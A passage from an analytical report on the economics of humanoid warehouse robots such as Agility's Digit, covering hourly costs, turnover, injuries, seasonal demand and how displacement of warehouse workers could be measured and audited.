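| $75,000 | $33,000 | $21 |
| $30,000 | $24,000 | $15 |
| Nothing | $18,000 | $11 |

These figures are Agility's direct costs and exclude profit, a helper and overheads. They are still the best argument for the optimists, because at launch prices Agility could cover those costs and offer a half-speed robot for slightly less than an American worker. It would struggle to do so for long, since it spent $111 million on its operations in 2025. At the planned fee, each rented robot contributes about $59,000 a year towards that spending, so Agility would need about 1,900 of them to cover it.

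As the last row shows, even a robot made of free parts would cost $11 per human hour, or $20 with one helper for every ten robots. Servicing could also cost more than $15,000, particularly for robots with fingers. Pei's figures on rated life make it conceivable that a robot would wear out both hands every month. At $930 per hand, the replacements alone would cost $22,000 a year.

New Market Pitch puts Digit's running cost at $10 to $25 an hour now, with a long-term target of $2 to $3, but doesn't explain either range. The $10 figure can't be what a customer pays, because at $102,000 a year the robot would have to work 10,200 hours, and a year has only 8,760. It could be Agility's own direct cost, which comes to $10 an hour if the robot works 4,800 hours a year.

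Almost everything would have to go right to reach the long-term target. If the robot has $30,000 of parts, lasts five years and works 20 hours a day, every day, Agility's direct cost is about $3.30 per scheduled hour. If it is available 90% of the time and works at half a person's pace, it costs $7 to do what a person does in an hour, which is about what a Mexican worker costs. "$3 an hour" may therefore be correct for an hour of the robot's time, but still be less than half the cost of getting an hour of a person's work done.

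The investment bank William Blair makes the strongest claim, that humanoids will eliminate labour cost as a factor and let industries spread around the world again. Labour costs wouldn't disappear, because even cheap robots need service and supervision. It is more plausible that low wages would matter less in deciding where to put a factory if robots did most of the work, since a robot costs about the same to run in Ohio as in Mexico. This doesn't apply to most warehouses, which have to be near their customers.

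### Turnover, injuries and quiet months

Agility argues that comparing a robot's cost with a wage leaves out much of what a worker costs. According to Fortune, Johnson told a conference in 2024 that "nobody wants these jobs" and that people get injured lifting and then quit. She also said the United States had about 1.1 million unfilled warehouse jobs. The warehousing industry itself employs only 1.8 million people, so that figure must include similar jobs elsewhere or be far too high.

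Turnover does not change the result much. If recruiting and training a replacement costs $4,000, replacing the whole workforce every year would add $2 to each hour worked. A warehouse that cannot fill a job at all might sensibly pay $62.50 an hour for a robot, because the alternative is a late order or a turned-away client. It should first find out how many people would apply at $30 an hour.

Johnson is right that the work is hard on people. US warehouses recorded 4.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, and 3.9 of those led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The rate across private industry was 2.3 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The $32 already includes some of the cost, because the official figures count insurance for injured workers. They will stop counting it with the data for December 2026, so later comparisons will need to add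 it back. If each case cost the employer another $20,000 in lost work and disruption, that would add 45 cents an hour. Injured workers bear much of the rest. That is a good reason to want robots to do the lifting, but it doesn't appear in a warehouse's accounts.

Seasonal demand raises the hourly cost of a robot that sits idle in quieter months. The number of US warehouse workers below management rose by 40,000, or 2.5%, between August and October 2026, and staffing can vary far more at single sites that handle Christmas orders. Temporary workers leave after the peak, but the warehouse keeps paying for a robot on a three-year contract. In a month with only one shift, a half-speed Digit at 80% availability costs about $127 per human hour. If a warehouse ran two shifts for three months of the year and one shift for the other nine, the yearly average would be $100 instead of $62.50.

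Robots have an advantage during the peak because they can work 20 hours a day for the same fee, while people earn overtime. A warehouse would do best to rent only as many robots as it can keep busy in its quietest month and hire people for the rest of the work. But that limits how many robots it needs, and it still has to hire extra people in the weeks when they are hardest to find.

Agility could take over the risk of quiet months from its customers by charging per tote. Its robots, each containing $150,000 of parts, would then bring in almost no revenue in a quiet month like February. Agility would also need to be much more confident in Digit's speed than its published material suggests it is.

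## Evidence that would show workers being displaced

Displacement is a fall in the human labour used for a given volume of work. Evidence of it would have to include both the number of items handled and the hours people worked in the same building over the same period. No humanoid maker or customer appears to have published both figures for any site.

### A site report that an auditor could check

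Warehouse software, payroll and the robots' own logs already contain most of what an operator would need to report.

| Line in the report | What to count | What an auditor could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on site | Robots in service each day, with spares and undelivered robots listed separately | Serial numbers seen on unannounced visits |
| Hours | Scheduled hours, including charging, and hours actually worked | Robot logs and shift plans |
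| Items per robot-hour | Correct items divided by scheduled hours | Scans in the warehouse management system |
| Errors | Every error, including those found later | Checks at the packing bench, customer returns |
| Interventions | Every intervention, on site or remote, with its length | Remote-connection logs and a random sample of video |
| Availability | Share of scheduled hours, with charging time left in | Robot logs and repair records |
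| Range of tasks | Hours and items for each task separately | Scans and shift plans |
| Human hours per thousand items | All paid hours, including agency staff, the maker's engineers and remote operators | Payroll, agency invoices and the maker's timesheets |

The operator should set the definitions before the robots arrive and publish every week's figures, including the bad ones. The record of human hours has to start at least a year earlier so that an auditor can compare one Christmas peak with another. The video is needed because a log may not show that someone freed a stuck package with a broom handle, as a viewer thought had happened during Figure's livestream.

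Suppose a site handles 200,000 items a week with 2,000 hours of human work, or 10 hours per thousand items. A year after the robots arrive, it handles 220,000 items a week with 1,980 hours from its own staff and agency workers. That is 9 hours per thousand, a fall of 10%. If the robot maker's engineers and remote operators work another 110 hours, the total is 9.5 hours per thousand, a fall of only 5%.

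### What driverless-car reports left out

California has tried something similar with driverless cars. For years it made companies that tested them report their mileage and their disengagements, which are times when the software gave up control or the driver had to take over. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But companies did not have to report disengagements by cars running under deployment permits, so a car's disengagements could go unreported once its maker moved it from testing into regular service. The reports also omitted less automated systems, which rely on the driver's attention.

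The results were easy to misread. Ranking companies by miles per disengagement favoured those that tested on quiet streets, and companies had some say over what counted as a disengagement. Google replayed its drivers' early takeovers in simulation and reported only those it judged necessary for safety. That was a sensible way for its engineers to find real faults, but it made Google's totals hard to compare with other companies' totals.

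California changed its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the new metrics, which include system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles travelled. The rules also set standards for remote staff. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the changes the department's most significant update since it first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

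A warehouse could report the number of breakdowns, blocked aisles, safety stops and dropped goods per thousand items. It should include robots in ordinary paid service and robots under remote control, because California's old reports on self-driving cars left out the equivalent cars. It should also describe the stock, because a robot that handles only identical totes has an easier job, like a self-driving car tested only on quiet streets.

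### Where the lost work would appear

If human hours per thousand items fall by 10% and orders grow by 11%, a warehouse needs about as many hours as before. The only displacement is that it doesn't hire the extra people it would otherwise have needed. If orders stay flat, the warehouse can shorten shifts, stop replacing people who leave, or lay people off.

Layoffs are the most visible of these and probably the least informative, because so many people leave anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes turnover only for transportation, warehousing and utilities together. In 2025 employers in that sector recorded 1.9 million quits, 1.4 million layoffs and discharges, and about 170,000 other departures, such as retirements. Quits and other departures came to roughly 2.4% of staff a month. At that rate, a warehouse that stopped hiring would shrink by 10% in four to five months without dismissing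 anyone. It would shrink by 30%, the most that Amazon expects at Stone Mountain, in about fifteen. (It might take longer in practice, since the people who have stayed longest are the least likely to quit.)

Shorter shifts are even harder to notice because they don't change the number of people employed. Non-management warehouse workers averaged 39.6 hours a week in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cutting one hour from each worker's week would remove as much work as 41,000 of them do in a week.

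Official surveys can also miss the displacement of agency workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) explains that these surveys count them as employees of the agency. A warehouse could therefore replace 50 of them with robots without changing the official count of warehouse employment. OSHA publishes the injury summaries that larger US warehouses send it each year, and these are more useful because they give the total hours worked at each site, including those of agency workers whom the warehouse supervises. They don't give the number of items handled, which would have to come from the operator.

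Robots also create work. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon employee who enters the robots' fenced area to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams, wearing a belt that makes nearby robots stop. Agility's Peggy Johnson said in 2024 that people who used to do physical warehouse work were becoming managers of the robots, according to Goldman. If a picker moves into such a job, picking hours fall and upkeep hours rise, so only the net loss of hours counts as displacement.

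### What the national figures can show

US warehouses employed 1,839,200 people in October 2026, almost exactly as many as in July. That was about 6% below the June 2022 peak of 1,960,300 given in FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report*, but 37% above the March 2020 level, just before the pandemic boom in online shopping.

Warehouse employment can fall sharply without humanoids. The industry employed 55,000 fewer people in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to FRED's *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage*, and GXO had three Digit robots at the time. In the wider sector, hires fell by 18% between 2022 and 2025, and layoffs rose by 35%. A better explanation than displacement is that employers were correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic, although displacement would produce similar figures.

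Monthly headlines are even less useful. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs, but that category also includes airlines and delivery firms. Couriers and messengers accounted for 71,000 of the 104,000 jobs the category had added between February and October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

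Output per hour for the whole industry could easily fail to show a real labour saving at fifty sites, because other factors can move the average so much. It fell by about 25% between 2020 and 2024, while Amazon was adding hundreds of thousands of robots. ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023) put the fall since 2015 at 35% and treated it as a reason to install more robots. Online orders are a likely cause of the decline, since picking single items takes far more labour than sending a full pallet to a shop.

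### The claim that nobody wants these jobs

Johnson's July 2024 figure of 1.1 million unfilled warehouse jobs doesn't fit the official data. Transportation, warehousing and utilities together had 319,000 openings in March of that year, and the record for that category is 637,000, according to GuruFocus' *Job Openings*, which republishes the government's series. Johnson may have been using a broader category that also includes wholesalers and retailers, which had between 1.0 and 1.2 million openings in mid-2024, according to GuruFocus.

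In September 2026 the narrower sector had 360,000 openings, up from 305,000 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*. Openings made up 4.8% of the sector's filled and unfilled jobs, compared with 4.5% across the economy. Warehouses employ about a quarter of the sector's workers, so their proportional share would be around 93,000 openings. The true number could be well above that, partly because the survey leaves out jobs that employers mean to fill through agencies, but it is very unlikely to be a million.

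People take these jobs. Employers in the sector hired 3.3 million people in 2025, equal to nearly half its workforce. Many then left, which supports Johnson's point about turnover, although quits had fallen by 28% since 2022. Employers also let 1.4 million people go in 2025. Some were seasonal staff, but firms probably wouldn't let so many go if they couldn't find replacements.

Some night shifts and remote sites probably can't find enough people at the wages they offer. If a warehouse has advertised a job for three months at the going local wage and had no suitable applicants, a robot that does the job displaces nobody. But if people keep taking the job and quitting, the robot displaces the next person who would have taken it.

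### Comparing sites with and without robots

More than half of the 2,000 supply-chain professionals surveyed by MIT and Mecalux, which sells warehouse automation, said their warehouse workforce had grown since they adopted AI (SupplyChainBrain's *AI Adoption Drives Warehouse Workforce Expansion*). This is poor evidence that AI creates warehouse jobs, because a company whose orders are growing is likely to buy technology and hire people in the same year. The respondents were also describing their own decisions, and AI tools include software that doesn't move goods.

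A better method is to compare the change at sites that get robots with the change at similar sites that don't. If human hours per thousand items fall from 10 to 9 at the first group and from 10 to 9.6 at the second, the robots account for at most 0.6 of the hour saved. Hours per item should have followed similar trends in both groups for a year or two before the robots arrived. The groups should also handle a similar mix of goods, because a site that switches from single items to full cartons will need less labour per item with or without robots.

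Companies don't choose sites for robots at random. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared similar manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. Higher wages gave those employers a reason to cut labour even without robots. Warehouses facing rising wages may behave the same way, and a simple comparison of sites with and without robots would then count cuts that would have happened anyway as an effect of the robots.

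To test whether humanoids displace workers, GXO could list twenty suitable warehouses, pick ten by lot to receive the robots, and give them to the others a year later. It would have to separate their effect from that of its other automation, which won't be easy because other new machines are due at its main US sites at about the same time as the Apollo humanoid. Installing the humanoids six months before or after the other machines would help.

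When robots aren't assigned to warehouses at random, researchers can look for delays unrelated to a site's need for labour. *Who Benefits from AI?*, a working paper on 9,300 automation projects at a multinational logistics company, used delays caused by the pandemic's supply-chain disruption and travel restrictions, and by an American import ban on some technology. If two warehouses wanted the same robots and a blocked shipment kept them from one, the warehouse without robots is a good comparison for the one that received them.

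Even a careful study needs enough sites to detect an effect. The Economic Policy Institute used a before-and-after method to estimate how warehouse employment in a county changes when Amazon opens a fulfilment centre. One of its estimates is a 37% rise after two years, with a range of 4% to 70%. Estimates based on a few sites with robots would have similarly wide ranges. If labour per item at similar warehouses varies by about ten percentage points for unrelated reasons, a study would need roughly 63 sites with robots and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving. For a 20% saving, it would need five or six of each. Digit will soon be in three GXO warehouses, so only a very large effect could be detected there.

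A company can also send its easiest orders to the site with robots. Labour per item will then fall there and rise at its other sites, so comparing the sites will double-count the gain. Adding up hours and items across the whole network guards against this.

### What earlier robots did to employment

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the best-known study of the subject, compares 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Some specialised in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in European countries to separate the effect of technical progress from changes specific to American firms. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

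Studies of single firms often find that employment grows after a firm adopts robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers expanded their workforces, but partly by taking business from competitors, and the overall effect on employment in their industries was negative. In warehousing, GXO could similarly adopt humanoids, win contracts with lower prices and hire more people, while a rival without robots lost more jobs than GXO added. A study of GXO alone would miss the rival's losses.

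*Technology and jobs* (2022), a literature review, found that 36% of the robot studies it examined supported a positive net effect on employment and 21% a negative one, with many of the rest finding little effect. Counting studies gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. It also mixes studies of firms with studies of whole regions, and the French results show that these can differ for good reason. Still, the mixed findings are a fair reason not to treat the 2020 estimate for the United States as a general rule.

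*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), a more recent study of American local labour markets, is also less gloomy, at least about older people. It finds that in areas more exposed to robots, employment of older workers rose and applications for disability benefits fell. Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 people, or 0.75 per cent. Robots may have taken over some of the tasks that wear people out, which would match Johnson's argument about heavy lifting, although most of the robots studied were fixed in place in factories.

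The closest study of warehouses themselves concerns injuries. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its traditional ones across more than 140 sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones, as George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports, and the increase was sharpest during peaks such as Prime Day. One explanation is that workers repeat the same reach all day at a faster pace when robots bring the shelves to them. Human hours per item can therefore fall partly because people are working harder. A site report should include injuries so that readers can tell when this is happening.

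None of these studies' estimates can be applied directly to humanoids. The 2020 American estimate implies that each factory robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs, counting the effects on local shops and suppliers. A humanoid that works two shifts at half a person's pace does less than one person's work.

### How many robots it would take

The number of robots needed to do the work of *W* people is

*W* × 2,000 ÷ (*H* × *A* × *P*),

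where 2,000 is a full-time worker's paid hours in a year, and *H*, *A* and *P* are again the robot's scheduled hours, availability and pace. The table uses October's employment figure, assumes 80% availability and holds the volume of work constant.

| Robot's pace and schedule | 1% of workers (18,400) | 10% (184,000) | Half (920,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of a person's pace, two shifts | 57,000 | 575,000 | 2.9 million |
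| Half pace, one shift | 46,000 | 460,000 | 2.3 million |
| Half pace, two shifts | 23,000 | 230,000 | 1.15 million |
| Half pace, 20 hours on 300 days | 15,000 | 153,000 | 770,000 |
| Full pace, 20 hours on 300 days | 7,700 | 77,000 | 380,000 |

In the middle row, doing 1% of American warehouse work would take 23,000 robots. Counterpoint estimates that about 1,100 humanoids went to warehouses worldwide in the first half of 2026. At that rate, supplying 23,000 would take more than ten years, even if every one went to the United States. Agility's factory in Salem could build that many in a little over two years at its full capacity of 10,000 a year. The 1,000 Digits in Agility's largest order would do the work of 800 people, or 0.04% of the workforce.

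The people needed to look after the robots would offset some of the job losses. If each person looked after ten robots, 23,000 robots would need 4,600 people across the two shifts, and the net reduction in jobs would be 0.75%. If each person looked after five, it would be 0.5%.

To do half of all warehouse work, humanoid robots would need skills they haven't yet shown. Stock clerks, order fillers and people who move goods by hand make up about 48% of the industry's workers, so the robots would have to do practically all of the picking, packing and lifting, or drive forklifts as well. The 1.15 million robots would average 48 per warehouse, at sites that now employ an average of 77 people. Tesla's Fremont line could build that many in fourteen months at its designed rate, so if the robots were good enough, manufacturing might not limit their use for long.

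A 1% displacement could not be detected in national figures, because warehouse employment fell by three times as much in the year to January 2026, when hardly any humanoids were at work. Displacement would be clear at a site where robots had cut labour per item by a fifth, well before the national effect reached 1%.

### Results that would count against displacement

The strongest evidence against displacement would be a fair comparison, after a year or more of regular work, in which human hours per thousand items fell no faster at sites with humanoids than at sites without them. It would be particularly convincing if the robots were handling many items, because the labour would then have moved into supervision, correction and repair instead of disappearing.

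Interventions that rise in proportion to the number of robots would also be evidence against displacement. If a site with three robots needs one helper and a site with thirty needs ten, the robots are not becoming easier to look after as the fleet grows. Customers returning robots when their contracts end would be further evidence against displacement, unless they were exchanging them for a newer model.

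Another possibility is that humanoids work well but mostly fill jobs that really had been vacant. Sites with robots would ship more goods with the same staff, and fewer orders would go out late. Labour per item would still fall, because the same number of people would be shipping more items. To tell this apart from displacement, an auditor would need to know how long the jobs had been vacant, what they paid, and whether the site kept hiring at its usual rate for other jobs.

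Some of the evidence that people will probably cite is inconclusive. Warehouse employment can rise even while humanoids displace workers, if orders are rising faster. A company can also displace workers while keeping a promise of no layoffs, because many people leave each year and it can cut jobs without replacing them. Conversely, a company that announces job cuts and a robot order in the same week may be cutting jobs because it lost a client, or because conveyors and wheeled robots now do the work. The announcement is evidence about humanoids only if the company can show which hours of work they replaced.
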